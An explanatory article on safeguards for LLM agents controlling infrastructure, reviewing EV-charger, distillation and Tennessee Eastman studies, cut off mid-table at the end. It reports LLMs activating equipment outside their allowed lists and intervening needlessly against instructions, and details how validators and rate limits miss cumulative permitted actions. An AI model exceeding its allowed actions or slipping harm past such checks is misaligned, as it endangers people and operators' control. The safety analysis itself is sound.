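# Rollback, rate limits and excluded actions in autonomous control of safety-critical infrastructure, and the rule against automated high-voltage switching

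## What are these safeguards, and where does the rule on high-voltage switching come from?

An autonomous control system changes equipment or its settings without asking a person first. Engineers have long built such systems from fixed logic, but some now build them around large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and propose them for vehicle chargers, power grids, chemical plants and computer networks. Because a bad command can take effect before a person reviews it, designers limit which actions the system may take (its action scope) and how often it may repeat them (a rate limit). They also have it return to the earlier state if a check afterwards fails (rollback), and they reserve a few actions for people (excluded actions), regardless of the model's confidence level. The standard example of an excluded action is high-voltage switching, which means opening or closing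 a device that connects or disconnects a high-voltage circuit.

When a fast charger for electric cars loses its data connection to the company running it, the operator can neither see it nor send it commands, even if the charger itself works, and the fault often waits for a technician. *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (Cherifi, 2026) describes Auralink, a system that would handle the fault on site. Once the connection has been down for 60 seconds, an AI agent on a local computer checks the charger's readings and its last 24 hours of history, looks up the relevant manuals and identifies a probable cause. If its confidence is high enough, and nobody is servicing the charger or updating its software, the agent runs a prepared script. The script records the charger's state, closes the dead connection, clears the stored connection data,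 waits five seconds, sets up encryption again, reconnects, announces the charger to the central system and checks that the charger reports itself available. Cherifi gives the script a mean running time of 42 seconds and a success rate of 94.7%. If the script fails, the case goes to an operator.

The worst likely outcome here is that the charger, which was already offline, stays offline. But the same computer has wired links to the charging equipment, and a fast charger contains contactors, electrically operated switches that connect several hundred volts to the car's battery. Letting the agent operate those switches would be more dangerous.

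### The layers of control

Industrial equipment already acts without people, in layers that work at very different speeds. Protective devices are the fastest. A protection relay measures the current and voltage on a line and, when it detects a fault, signals a circuit breaker to open within milliseconds. In its 2023 guide to the security of industrial control systems, NIST, the US standards institute, notes that such devices usually carry their own programming and can act without instructions from a control centre. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites also have safety systems that bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. Engineers often keep these systems separate from the ordinary controls so that a control failure cannot disable them.

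Regulating loops handle routine control. In each loop, a sensor repeatedly measures a value such as temperature or pressure, a controller compares it with the desired value (the set point), and an actuator such as a valve or motor corrects the difference. Supervisory control, the layer above, gathers data from many machines or sites and sends them new set points. In one NIST example, a control centre polls its field devices at intervals such as 5 or 60 seconds. Human operators watch the displays, adjust set points and step in when something looks wrong.

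In its list of design considerations, NIST says that automatic controllers may be necessary for processes that need a speed and regularity humans may be unable to deliver. It also says that human oversight of a dangerous process is essential in most safety-critical operations. Both considerations apply to high-voltage switching.

AI agents mostly enter at the supervisory layer or above it. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from six other countries, sorts industrial systems into levels from 0 (sensors and actuators) to 5 (the business network). It places predictive models, which forecast failures or flag odd readings, at levels 0 to 3. It places LLMs typically at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant but do not control the machinery.

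Researchers have been moving LLMs further down the control hierarchy. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes "manager" agents that plan production and, one level below them, "operator" agents that issue commands to equipment, while conventional controllers carry out the repetitive, fixed functions. *From Detection to Action* (2026) lists similar supervisory designs in manufacturing, as well as experiments with LLMs at even lower levels. In one, an LLM read the sensors of a heating and cooling system at each time step and set the thermostat or fan directly.

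Ordinary practice looks more cautious. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that electricity companies use AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance, and that outputs nobody can audit hold back wider use. Research on computer networks, where a wrong change can also take a service down, shows a similar pattern. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews 185 works on AI agents in network and IT operations. It finds fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change configurations or run a control loop by themselves.

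### The Auralink system and its test

Few studies cover systems like Auralink, which are built to act. Each site computer supervises between 1 and 50 charging points. Cherifi gives two reasons for running the agent there instead of in a distant data centre. The first is availability. If the cloud service works 99.9% of the time, the mobile network 92% and the site computer 99.7%, all three work together only 0.999 × 0.92 × 0.997 ≈ 91.6% of the time. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, and the 92% comes from places with poor reception, such as underground car parks, so the result describes a bad site more than a typical one. The second reason is staffing. Cherifi argues that human operators can't handle 500 incidents a day across a network of 10,000 stations at a tolerable cost or speed.

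The system's largest model, which has 675 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), runs in the cloud and looks for patterns across the whole network. A model with 14 billion parameters handles diagnosis on site. The smallest, with half a billion, runs in the charger's firmware, where Cherifi has it monitor safety and lets it take immediate protective action. Elsewhere, relays and fixed logic do this job, not a learned model. Cherifi does not explain how this fits with the ban on operating high-voltage contactors, although the obvious way to protect a charger is to cut off the current.

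Cherifi evaluated Auralink on 18,000 incidents labelled by certified technicians. Communication faults made up 30% of them, authorisation faults 18% and power electronics faults 15%, with smaller shares for firmware, mechanical, payment and grid faults. Auralink resolved 78% of the incidents without human help and identified the right cause in 87.6%. Of the unresolved incidents, half were passed to a human because Auralink's confidence was too low, and another 28% needed new hardware.

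These results come from a corpus of incidents, not from chargers in service. Nothing was physically repaired, so "resolved" presumably means that the system chose a remedy that was correct according to the labels or a simulation. Cherifi acknowledges most of the weaknesses. The mix of faults was engineered and matches no particular network, and the test incidents share their format with the training examples, which may inflate the scores. Cherifi also founded the company that develops Auralink, designed the system, and carried out every evaluation alone.

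There is some reason to doubt the comparisons too. The best rival LLM resolved 31.2% of the incidents, but the rivals were general models from 2024 (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) that were given no worked examples and could not search the manuals. A conventional rule-based system resolved none. Yet Cherifi reports that commercial platforms, which rely mainly on hand-written rules, claim to resolve up to 80% of issues remotely. Cherifi says their figure includes simple resets and reboots. That may well be right, but it is unclear how much of the 78% also consists of simple resets.

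Even at face value, the results show why the system needs limits. Cherifi reports a false-positive rate of 3.8%. If this means the share of confident actions that fail, as it does elsewhere in the paper, then the network with 500 incidents a day would see about 390 automatic repairs daily, of which about 15 would fail. A failed reconnection does little harm, so how much these failures matter depends on which actions they could include.

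### Three tiers and four fail-safes

Cherifi sorts actions by how much damage they could do.

| Tier | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Resetting the communication protocol, retrying a connection, adjusting a configuration parameter | The agent, if its confidence is high enough |
| Elevated | Ending a charging session, changing the power level, resetting the authorisation cache | A person confirms, even when confidence is high |
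| Critical | High-voltage switching, overriding thermal protection | A person only |

Firmware updates also need confirmation, because a failed update can leave a charger unusable. Under Cherifi's rule, the agent never executes actions in the critical tier, whatever its confidence score. The paper separately lists the equipment and software that the ban covers, including high-voltage DC contactors, grid protection relays, emergency stops, firmware that affects safety functions, and the certificates that prove a device's identity. Cherifi justifies the critical tier by the potential for physical harm or property damage. The ban is one engineer's design decision, and Cherifi cites no standard, accident or experiment to support it.

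Four fail-safe mechanisms apply to the actions the agent is still allowed to take. Fixed rules, independent of the model's reasoning, check each action before it runs. Rollback reverses an action if verification afterwards does not find the charger in the expected state. A rate limit allows at most three similar actions in any five minutes, which restricts how often the agent can repeat a mistake. This risk is easy to underrate because people tend to judge an AI system by how often it is right. A post on the community site of the IET, the British-based engineering institution, gives an example from office software, where a wrong decision that would be noise if made once becomes an incident when applied to 5,000 support tickets.

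The remaining mechanism is the watchdog timer, which in its classic form is a counter that runs separately from the program it guards. The program must reset the counter at regular intervals. If the program hangs and misses a reset, the counter runs out and triggers a restart or an alarm. Auralink starts the timer when an action begins and hands the action to a human if it exceeds its time limit. The reconnection script has a total limit of 300 seconds, and some steps have shorter limits, such as 30 seconds for the central system's acceptance.

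In Cherifi's printed procedure for running repair scripts, the program compares the elapsed time with the limit just before each step. If a step never finishes, the program never reaches the next comparison, so this check alone cannot catch a complete hang. Catching one requires a timer outside the program or a limit on each step, and the printed script sets no limit of its own on the step that reconnects. A watchdog also cannot stop a wrong action that finishes on time, because it checks only how long the action takes.

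### What counts as high voltage

Cherifi sets the threshold for contactors at 60 volts of direct current (DC) and calls this the low-voltage boundary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes the main international standards for electrical equipment. That attribution looks wrong, because 60 volts is far below the IEC's upper limits for low voltage. The entry *low voltage* (1985) in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, gives the generally accepted limit as 1,000 volts of alternating current (AC). For DC, the limit in the IEC's standard for electrical installations is 1,500 volts, according to *Low Voltage*, a reference page from the international engineering association IEEE.

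Cherifi's threshold comes from a different source, the car industry. In a 2010 text on vehicle safety, UNECE, the United Nations commission that administers international vehicle regulations, defined high voltage as anything above 60 and up to 1,500 volts DC, or above 30 and up to 1,000 volts AC.

Power engineers use "high voltage" for much higher voltages. The IEC's Electropedia entry *high voltage* (1985) gives the term two meanings. In general it means any voltage above low voltage, and more narrowly it means the upper range of voltages used for bulk transmission in power systems. Transmission lines commonly run at 100,000 volts or more. A contactor that connects 800 volts DC to a car is low-voltage equipment under the IEC's definition, though a vehicle engineer would call it high-voltage.

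The definition of high voltage determines which equipment Cherifi's ban covers. Under the vehicle definition, it covers the main contactors of every fast charger. Under the IEC's, it would exclude all of those contactors up to 1,500 volts DC and apply instead to equipment such as the switchgear on the grid side of a large site's transformer. A mistake with a contactor threatens a driver, a technician or a battery, while one with a transmission breaker can black out a town, so an argument that justifies the ban for one device may not justify it for the other.

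Most of the actions that an operator might want to automate fall somewhere between handling a dropped data connection and operating a transmission breaker, and for each one it matters which harms a given safeguard can limit. A cap of three actions in five minutes does not limit the damage caused by the first action. Rollback can restore a setting, but it cannot undo an injury to someone who was touching the conductor when the contactor closed.

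## How is an autonomous system kept to a fixed set of actions?

Engineers keep an AI system within its action scope by giving it a closed list of actions, limiting the size of each action, checking every proposal against fixed rules that run outside the model, and simulating the proposal before carrying it out.

### Closed lists and bounds

A closed list names every action the system may take, and the software blocks anything else. This is safer than a list of forbidden actions, which protects only against dangers someone anticipated. Bilal and colleagues formalize this idea for agents that manage computer networks. They define each level of autonomy by three sets: tools for reading data, tools for making changes, and gates the agent cannot bypass, such as policy checks and approvals. They also separate permission to propose a change from permission to make it, so an agent may draft a new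 router configuration without being able to install it.

*Closed-Loop Autonomous Software Development via Jira-Integrated Backlog Orchestration* (Calboreanu, 2026) describes such a list in software maintenance, where an LLM helps repair a product of about 1.3 million lines of code. The list consists of about 120 fix plans, each of which specifies the type of change, the conditions that must hold beforehand, the checks that must pass afterwards, and how the case reaches a person if they don't. Widening the scope requires changing the written policy, updating the plans and repeating the analysis of possible failures. People still do a good deal of the work. The system completed six of ten security tickets, and a person wrote the code change for two of those six.

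The software has to enforce the list of allowed actions, because a model may not keep to a list that is only in its instructions. In the simulated mixing plant of *From Detection to Action*, the prompt told the LLM which pumps and valves belonged to each step of the process. GPT-4o-mini never left out a required device, but it sometimes added others. In the runs with a worn pump, it kept switching on the main pump, so 71 of its 184 activations were of equipment not on the list. It completed only 5 of those 10 runs. GPT-4.1-mini made no such mistake in 60 runs. Both are small models that newer ones have long overtaken, so the error rate is a poor guide to current systems. But a list enforced in software takes little effort to add and works the same way with any model.

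A listed action can still do harm if it is too large. Designers therefore set a minimum and maximum for each adjustable quantity, and usually a maximum change per step. Calboreanu's system applies the same idea to code. Changes under 50 lines get the standard review, changes of 50 to 200 lines get extra checks, and longer changes go to a person.

Some bounds restrict how values relate to each other. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) has an LLM set targets for a simulated distillation column, which separates a mixed liquid into a lighter product at the top and a heavier one at the bottom. Fixed code rejects any pair of targets that would put less of the light component in the top product than in the bottom one. A limiter then introduces each accepted change gradually.

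Constant bounds can rule out a reactor temperature of 300 °C, but they cannot catch a temperature that is usually fine and wrong only on a particular day.

### Fixed rules outside the model

Rules that take the equipment's current state into account can catch some of those cases. In Auralink, the charger system from the previous section, a procedure that Cherifi calls Algorithm 10 applies them. It takes one proposed action and works through these steps:

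1. It classifies the action as critical, elevated or standard.
2. If the action is critical, it rejects it.
3. Otherwise it goes through the safety rules, picks out those that apply to this action in the charger's present state, and records any that the action would violate.
4. If it finds violations, it looks for conditions that permit an override. Without an override, it rejects the action.
5. It checks the rate limit and then approves the action, with a note of any overrides.

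The system rejects critical actions before it looks for overrides, so no override can release a critical action as long as it was classified correctly. The other rules can be overridden, but Cherifi does not explain what conditions permit this, or whether a person or a program decides. If a person decides, this is an ordinary exception procedure, but if a program does, the "safety rule" is a default that other code can set aside.

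The gap is clearer for elevated actions, such as ending a charging session. A person is supposed to confirm them, but Algorithm 10 rejects only critical actions and handles elevated ones like standard ones. The confirmation may happen elsewhere in the software, but none of the printed procedures includes it. In Cherifi's sample training record, a firmware patch is labeled "elevated" while the field for required escalation is set to false.

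The main loop, Algorithm 5, has a further problem. When the model has diagnosed a fault with enough confidence, the loop submits the single action named in the diagnosis to the safety check. If the action passes, the loop runs the whole playbook (the prepared script) that the diagnosis also names. The playbook for a lost connection has eight steps, and the procedure that executes them never calls the safety check again. Nothing in the printed code confirms that the approved action and the playbook match. The playbook has its own safety label, "non_critical", but this is not one of the three classes that Algorithm 10 uses.

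Published pseudocode is often looser than the program it summarises, so the real software may be stricter. There is also a decent argument for approving a script as a whole. Engineers can take their time reviewing a fixed sequence before it is deployed, and they can see how its steps interact, which checking each step separately would not reveal. This works only if the script does not change after the review and its safety class reflects its most dangerous step. Cherifi describes no such review. Running Algorithm 10 again before each step would be a simple extra protection.

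### Simulating an action before taking it

In a chemical plant, an action may take hours to show its full effect. A rule based only on current readings will miss a problem that develops slowly, so some designs use a model of the plant to predict the later effects of a proposed action.

Rosenthal's LLM proposes new purity targets for the distillation column every five minutes. Before passing them on, a program that Rosenthal calls the gate simulates the next 30 minutes under the proposed targets, starting from the column's current state. The simulation keeps the ordinary controllers running and holds the disturbance constant. The gate then checks the result against nine fixed limits on purity, liquid levels, flows and actuator range. If the simulation breaks a limit or fails to finish, the gate blocks the proposal and keeps the last targets it accepted.

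The gate limited the effect of one serious failure. After a 20% increase in the feed at one operating point, the ungated LLM changed its purity target to match the drifting purity in 6 of 10 runs. The gate reduced the accumulated purity error of the worst runs from about 11.5 to 0.77, compared with about 0.38 for a conventional predictive controller. Adding one clarifying instruction to the prompt eliminated the failure in all 10 runs.

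The gate also blocked correct proposals. Of its 590 blocks, 534 occurred because the operator's target purity for the top product, 0.99, was also the upper safety limit. After some disturbances the ordinary controllers settled slightly above that value, so the simulation showed a violation even when the LLM proposed the correct target. In 221 cases the gate blocked the operator's own target and then restored it. At one operating point where the LLM normally performed well, all 50 runs ended at the first step because the target failed the test and the gate had no earlier target to fall back on.

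Some of these blocks helped by accident. In 318 cases, the gate replaced an off-target proposal with the operator's target, which Rosenthal counts as a useful correction. At least 262 of these corrections came from the badly placed limit, since 534 and 318 add up to 262 more than the total of 590. In three of the five scenarios at the column's normal operating point, the gate blocked 11 of every 12 proposals. The column then ran on a fixed target, with the LLM in effect disconnected, and did as well as or better than it had with the LLM in charge. Rosenthal's preferred remedy is to set the target slightly inside the limit, but nobody has tested this.

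Simulation is also limited by its model of the plant. The simulator in *From Detection to Action* can test a recovery plan only against faults that someone has already modelled, but plans most need testing against new kinds of fault. Rejecting bad plans also does not ensure that the system will find a good one. When the cooling valve of a simulated reactor stuck nearly shut, GPT-4o-mini failed in 6 of 10 runs, mostly because it kept proposing set points that the simulation rejected until it ran out of attempts. A fixed fallback policy then took over.

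### The Tennessee Eastman study

*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested all four techniques together on a larger plant, the Tennessee Eastman process. This is a simulated chemical plant that control engineers have used as a test problem since 1993. It links a reactor that gives off heat, a condenser, a separator, a compressor that recycles unreacted gas, and a stripper, the vessel that purifies the liquid product. The plant is unstable without control. Its interlocks shut it down if the reactor reaches 3,000 kPa or 175 °C, or if the liquid level in the reactor, separator or stripper gets too high or too low.

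Conventional controllers operate the valves throughout. They can also use composition trims, which correct the mix of reactants, and override loops, which cut production when the pressure nears its limit. Every episode under an LLM starts with both switched off, as they might be in a real plant whose composition analysers are out of service.

At each decision, the LLM names a probable cause and chooses one action. It may:

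- move one of nine set points (production rate, reactor pressure, reactor temperature, three vessel levels, product grade and two targets for the reactant mix);
- switch on the composition trims or the override loops, which then stay on;
- start one of four procedures that engineers have audited in advance (a staged production cut of 25% or 50%, a pressure reduction, or a slowdown to the lowest stable rate);
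- do nothing;
- order an orderly shutdown.

The LLM cannot directly command the 11 valves or the reactor's agitator. It makes decisions when a new alarm occurs or at a routine check every two hours. Its decisions must be at least 15 minutes apart, and it can make at most 12 in a 48-hour episode.

A validator first checks that the action is on the list, that the new value and the step are within bounds, and that enough time has passed since the last adjustment. For set-point moves and changes to the control loops, it then copies the exact state of the plant and runs two six-hour simulations, one with the action and one without. It vetoes the action if any of four conditions holds. In these conditions, t is the predicted time until a trip (infinite if there is none within six hours), P is the smallest predicted distance below the pressure limit, and H is the smallest predicted distance below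 the temperature limit. The subscript a marks the simulation with the action, and 0 marks the one without.

| Veto condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t_a < ∞ and t_0 = ∞ | The action causes a trip that would not otherwise happen |
| t_a < t_0 − 0.1 h | The action brings a trip forward by more than six minutes |
| P_a < 25 kPa and P_a ≤ P_0 − 1 kPa | The action leaves little pressure margin and costs at least 1 kPa of it |
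| H_a < 3 °C and H_a ≤ H_0 − 1 °C | The action leaves little temperature margin and costs at least 1 °C of it |

Suppose an action would leave a pressure margin of 20 kPa. If doing nothing would leave 30 kPa, the validator vetoes the action, because 20 kPa is below the 25 kPa threshold and more than 1 kPa below the margin from doing nothing. If doing nothing would leave 20.5 kPa, the action passes even though the margin is below 25 kPa, because the action lowers it by only 0.5 kPa.

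The comparison with doing nothing makes sense in an emergency, when the plant may already be close to its limits and a fixed threshold could block the action that would help. It would also have prevented the 221 pointless blocks by Rosenthal's gate, since replacing a target with itself changes nothing. But an action that reduces the pressure margin from 200 to 26 kPa still passes, because 26 is above the threshold. The validator also has no margin condition for vessel levels, because the vessels exist to absorb surges, so it reacts to a level only if it predicts a trip within six hours.

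After a veto, the LLM learns the reason and may revise its proposal once. If that fails too, the system does nothing.

Alhazmi started the simulator from the plant's true state and gave it the disturbance, information that no real plant could provide. The LLM could also query the same simulator before choosing. The failures in this study therefore came from the LLM's decisions or the screening method, not from a poor plant model. A real installation would have forecasting errors as well.

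### What the study found

The test had 13 scenarios, each run with three sets of measurement noise, for a total of 39 episodes per controller. In 15 episodes, the right response was to leave the plant alone. In another 15, the conventional controllers would trip the plant unless someone switched on the additions. The remaining nine involved changes of product grade. Alhazmi compared the LLMs with the conventional controllers and with a "scripted supervisor", a table of nine alarm-response rules that used the same information, actions and validator as the LLMs.

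| Controller | Episodes continued to 48 hours (of 39) | Needless interventions (of 15 episodes) | Mean production (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, additions off | 24 | 0 | 754 |
| Conventional, additions on | 39 | 0 | 1,123 |
| Scripted supervisor | 39 | 4 | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high effort (main model) | 39 | 9 | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low effort | 38 | 7 | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 12 | 1,001 |
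| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 12 | 1,058 |

Only three of the LLMs' 156 episodes ended in a trip, and the LLMs succeeded in nearly all the episodes in which the reduced conventional controllers failed. It is much less clear that their reasoning caused these results. The scripted supervisor also avoided every trip. It ended with the right diagnosis in only 3 of 39 episodes, compared with 26 for the main model, so avoiding a trip evidently required little understanding of the fault.

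A likelier explanation is that the action list already included what was needed to prevent trips. Any supervisor that switches on both additions restores full conventional control, under which the plant never tripped in these episodes. In a separate set of scenarios, Alhazmi applied a single fixed response to each disturbance, and switching on the override loops kept the plant running in every family of disturbances reported. A seemingly cautious 25% production cut did no better than inaction against changes in feed composition, with the plant tripping in 91% of those cases. A good action list can therefore make a mediocre supervisor look safe, but the supervisor still has to choose the right action.

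The validator contributed little. Alhazmi repeated the main model's 39 episodes without the six-hour simulation check, and then without any validator, and the plant ran to the end of every episode. In the original run, the simulation check had rejected none of the model's 468 decisions, and the simpler checks had rejected three, all for steps slightly over the limit.

Validators can still be useful, since this test used the strongest model, which had proposed nothing that the simulation would have stopped. That model could also still run its own simulations before choosing an action. The weaker configurations had more rejections: 10 for Sonnet-5 at low effort, 13 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 27 for GLM-5.2. Repeating their episodes without the validator would have been more informative, but Alhazmi did not do this.

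The 468 decisions come to exactly 12 per episode, the maximum. With a routine check every two hours, the main model must have used up its allowance by about the middle of each 48-hour episode, and the conventional controllers ran the plant alone after that.

### How permitted actions add up to a trip

All three trips happened in the same place, the stripper, and hours after the decisions that led to them.

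Sonnet-5 at low effort caused one of them. It mistook a reactant imbalance for a sticking valve, changed vessel levels four times, and switched on the composition trims only after 4.6 hours. The stripper overfilled at 11.6 hours. In the same episode at high effort, the model found the true cause, switched on the trims first, and kept the plant running.

GLM-5.2 caused the other two. In one, the conventional controllers would have absorbed the disturbance on their own, but GLM-5.2 took five actions between hours 4.0 and 9.6. These set off a large swing in the liquid levels, and the stripper ran empty at 16.5 hours. In the other, it diagnosed the fault correctly and switched on the trims, but half an hour later it dropped that diagnosis and began responding to a loss of feed that had not occurred. The stripper overfilled at 22 hours.

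Alhazmi reports in one passage that all three trips occurred without a rejection by the validator. Another passage describes two vetoes by the simulation check, the only two in the study, both in the episode that Sonnet-5 lost at low effort. The two accounts are consistent if the first covers only actions that the system carried out, all of which had passed. In that case, the validator stopped two bad proposals in that episode, but the plant still tripped.

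The validator missed the danger because it tests each action separately and simulates only six hours ahead. Suppose an action lets slightly more liquid into the stripper than flows out, so that the vessel will overfill in eight hours. The six-hour simulation shows no trip, so the validator allows the action. Three hours later, the overflow is five hours away and appears in the simulation. But it will now happen even if the LLM does nothing more, because the earlier action has already changed the plant's state. The validator therefore allows a new action that brings the overflow forward by five minutes, since the rule tolerates six minutes.

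The same thing can happen to the pressure margin. An action that reduces the margin by 0.9 kPa never triggers the pressure veto, however thin the margin already is. If their effects added up, twelve such actions would reduce it by almost 11 kPa without triggering the veto. Each check starts from the state that the previous actions left, so no check measures the total reduction.

The plant model is more complicated than a filling tank because recycled gas and liquid carry the effect of each change around the whole plant, and a second change may arrive before the first has taken full effect. A longer simulation would catch some of these cases. In the episode where the stripper ran empty, the trip came 6.9 hours after the last action, just outside the six-hour window. But a longer window would have produced a veto only if that last action had made things worse, and the four earlier actions may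 already have caused the problem by then.

Rosenthal's distillation column failed in a similar way, even though its gate uses fixed limits instead of a comparison with doing nothing. When the LLM began to follow the drifting purity, each early proposal led to a stable half hour within all nine limits, so the gate accepted it. When a later proposal broke a limit, the gate held the last accepted target, which had already drifted. The gate kept the error from growing, but the column did not return to its proper purity within the hour in any of the runs checked.

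Alhazmi proposes screening sequences of actions and rejecting quick reversals of set points that could make the vessel levels swing. The system would also compare measured levels with those it had predicted after earlier actions, and hand control to fixed logic or a person when the two diverge. Nobody has tested these ideas on this plant. Screening sequences is difficult because the LLM chooses each later action only when it reaches that step, and a validator can test a plan only if the LLM commits to it in advance. Comparing predictions with measurements avoids this problem because it requires no knowledge of future actions, but the system must detect the divergence while there is still time to correct it.

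### The cost of restraint

A simpler way to prevent harmful sequences is to take fewer actions. Across the four LLM configurations, the supervisor intervened in 40 of the 60 episodes in which it should have left the plant alone. Only one of those interventions ended in a trip, and the rest did no lasting damage. But the GLM-5.2 episode shows that a series of unnecessary changes can be harmful.

The LLMs intervened even though the prompt told them to hold back when a disturbance would correct itself, and every summary of the plant's state included an exact six-hour forecast of what would happen if they did nothing. Instructions can help, since Rosenthal's one-line correction to a prompt worked perfectly, but that correction addressed an LLM's misreading of its goal. Here the goal was clear, and a reminder was not enough to stop the LLMs from acting.

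Alhazmi therefore recommends a software gate that blocks any action when the forecast without that action stays within safe limits and on target. In a small pilot with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on four of the scenarios, a conservative version of the gate cut autonomous coverage, the share of running time that the system manages without handing control to an operator, from 1.00 to 0.408. In a 48-hour episode, that would leave an operator in charge for about 28 hours. Removing the simulator's knowledge of the disturbance, which no real plant would have, reduced coverage only to 0.845 without the gate, and to 0.395 with it.

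Four scenarios and one model are too few to show how much autonomy a restrained system must give up, and a less conservative gate might reduce autonomy far less. Alhazmi also does not report how many needless interventions or trips the gate prevented in the pilot, so the safety benefit of those 28 hours of an operator's time is unknown.

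## What does a rate limit prevent, and how is one set?

A rate limit requires only a record of an AI system's recent actions and a maximum number allowed. Once the count reaches the maximum, the software blocks the next action, however good the reasons for it may seem. Using forecasts to decide when to hold the system back would also require a good model of the plant.

The simplest use of a rate limit is to stop an agent from repeating a repair that does not work. If an agent resets a charger with a damaged cable, the fault will remain, and without a limit the agent may keep resetting it all night. Two controllers can also undo each other's work. If one program raises a site's power limit to charge cars faster and another lowers it to protect the supply, each correction triggers the next. In a related failure during the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025, one automated program deleted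 network settings that another had just applied. Even otherwise harmless repetition wears out equipment, because a switch's contacts erode slightly each time they interrupt a current. Software can also copy a mistake to thousands of machines before anyone notices.

A rate limit keeps the number of wrong actions down until a person steps in, but it doesn't fix any of these faults. Its value depends on how low that number is and on whether anyone notices them.

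### Four ways to count

The usual forms of rate limit differ mainly in how they treat bursts. In this comparison, the agent acts as often as each rule permits.

| Form | Example rule | Actions possible at once | In the first 5 minutes | In a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | At most 3 actions in any 5 minutes | 3 | 3 | 864 |
| Token bucket | Each action costs one token; the bucket holds 3 and gains one every 100 seconds | 3 | 5 | 866 |
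| Minimum wait | At least 100 seconds between actions | 1 | 3 | 864 |
| Total budget | 12 actions, then none until a person resets the count | 12 | 12 | 12 |

A sliding window counts actions over the five minutes before each new proposal. A counter that resets at fixed times would allow three actions just before the reset and three more just after it. A token bucket lets the agent save unused allowance for a burst. A minimum wait between actions prevents bursts and gives each action time to take effect. A wait of 100 seconds is long enough for a charger that reconnects in 42 seconds, but far too short for a chemical plant where problems appear hours later. A total budget, such as the 12 decisions per episode in the Tennessee Eastman study, limits the number of decisions without limiting how quickly the agent makes them.

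Only the budget stops a misguided agent. The window, the bucket and the wait slow it down, but each has still allowed more than 860 actions by the end of the day.

### Auralink's three actions in five minutes

Cherifi limits Auralink to three similar actions in any sliding five-minute window. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so the rule would still allow a single station 3 × 288 = 864 similar actions a day, which is a lot if the actions are charger resets. Cherifi doesn't explain the choice of three actions or five minutes.

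The printed check may allow one more action than the limit of three. Algorithm 10, the safety check from the previous section, fetches the station's actions from the last 300 seconds, counts those similar to the proposed one, and rejects the proposal if the count is greater than the limit. After three similar actions, the count is 3, which is not greater than 3, so a fourth action passes and the fifth fails. The check would work as described if the record already included the proposed action, but nothing in the printed procedure adds it. Changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" would fix this. Without that change, the agent can take four actions every 300 seconds, or 1,152 a day.

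The rate limit does not count retries. If verification fails at the end of a playbook, the playbook can start again without a new check, and the reconnection playbook permits three retries. One approved action can therefore lead to four reconnection attempts, and three approvals can lead to 12, although only about seven attempts of 42 seconds each would fit into five minutes.

When the rate check rejects an action, the main loop rightly passes the case to an operator. But the loop doesn't stop the agent from trying again once the old actions have dropped out of the window. As another safeguard, Cherifi lowers the confidence score for the next action at a station if one has failed there in the past 24 hours. However, the printed loop records every playbook it runs as a success without checking the result. If the real software does the same, those failures may never lower the score.

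Cherifi does not define "similar". If it means the same command with the same parameters, an agent could respond to one lost connection with three reconnections, three protocol resets and three changes to a configuration setting within five minutes. That is nine interventions on one fault without reaching any limit. The limit would also fail to stop two controllers in conflict, one raising a power limit and the other lowering it, because those are different commands. Counting every action on the charger together would cover both cases, but three resets of the payment terminal would then block an unrelated reconnection.

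The software would avoid most of this by counting everything done to each component, whatever the command, and separately counting all attempts to fix each fault.

### Limits per device and per fleet

Algorithm 10 counts actions at each station separately, so it permits 8.64 million similar actions a day across the 10,000-station network that Cherifi uses as an example. The first five minutes matter more because nobody is likely to have noticed anything yet, and the stations could take 30,000 actions in that time without any of them exceeding its limit.

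This matters mainly because the stations share a model and so can fail together. Auralink's cloud tier retrains the model weekly and sends the updated weights to the sites. If an update made the model mistake a normal reading for a lost connection, every site could start trying to repair healthy chargers on the same morning. Cherifi's update procedure compares each new version with the old one on a validation set before distributing it. This lowers the risk but cannot reveal errors on kinds of readings that the set does not include.

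A cap on the whole fleet limits this sort of damage. The network's expected 390 automatic repairs a day average about 1.4 every five minutes, so a cap of 20 in five minutes would leave ample room for an ordinary busy spell. If people took half an hour to notice a bad update, it could cause at most 120 wrong actions in that time, instead of a possible 180,000.

A fleet-wide cap is hard to enforce because it needs a shared counter, and Cherifi wants each site to run for 72 hours or more without a network connection. A disconnected site cannot check the counter. The operator could give every station a small offline allowance, say two actions a day, but that would still allow 20,000 actions if a mobile network failure cut off the whole fleet. The fleet cap is still worth having, but it is weakest during a widespread loss of communication, which is also when Auralink has the most to do.

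### Lockout, anti-pumping and duty cycles

Electrical engineers have long dealt with repeated automatic actions. Most faults on distribution lines are temporary, according to the Rural Utilities Service's *Design Guide for Sectionalizing Distribution Lines* (2012). For example, a branch may touch a wire and fall away. Utilities therefore install reclosers, switches that cut the power when they detect a fault, wait, and then restore it. If the fault is still there, the recloser opens again.

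*Discovering and Diagnosing Protection Anomalies on Distribution Systems* (Wischkaemper, Benner and colleagues, 2023) describes a common recloser setting called "four trips to lockout". The recloser opens quickly on the first two trips and more slowly on the last two, and after the fourth it stays open until somebody restores service by hand. If the line recovers earlier, the recloser resets itself, so the limit is four trips in total for each fault.

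Stopping after so few attempts makes sense because each failure is evidence that the fault is permanent. Take 100 faults, of which 90 are temporary, and suppose that each attempt clears 80% of the temporary faults that remain. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

| Attempt | Temporary faults left | Permanent faults | Chance that the attempt works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 72% |
| 2 | 18 | 10 | 51% |
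| 3 | 3.6 | 10 | 21% |
| 4 | 0.7 | 10 | 5% |

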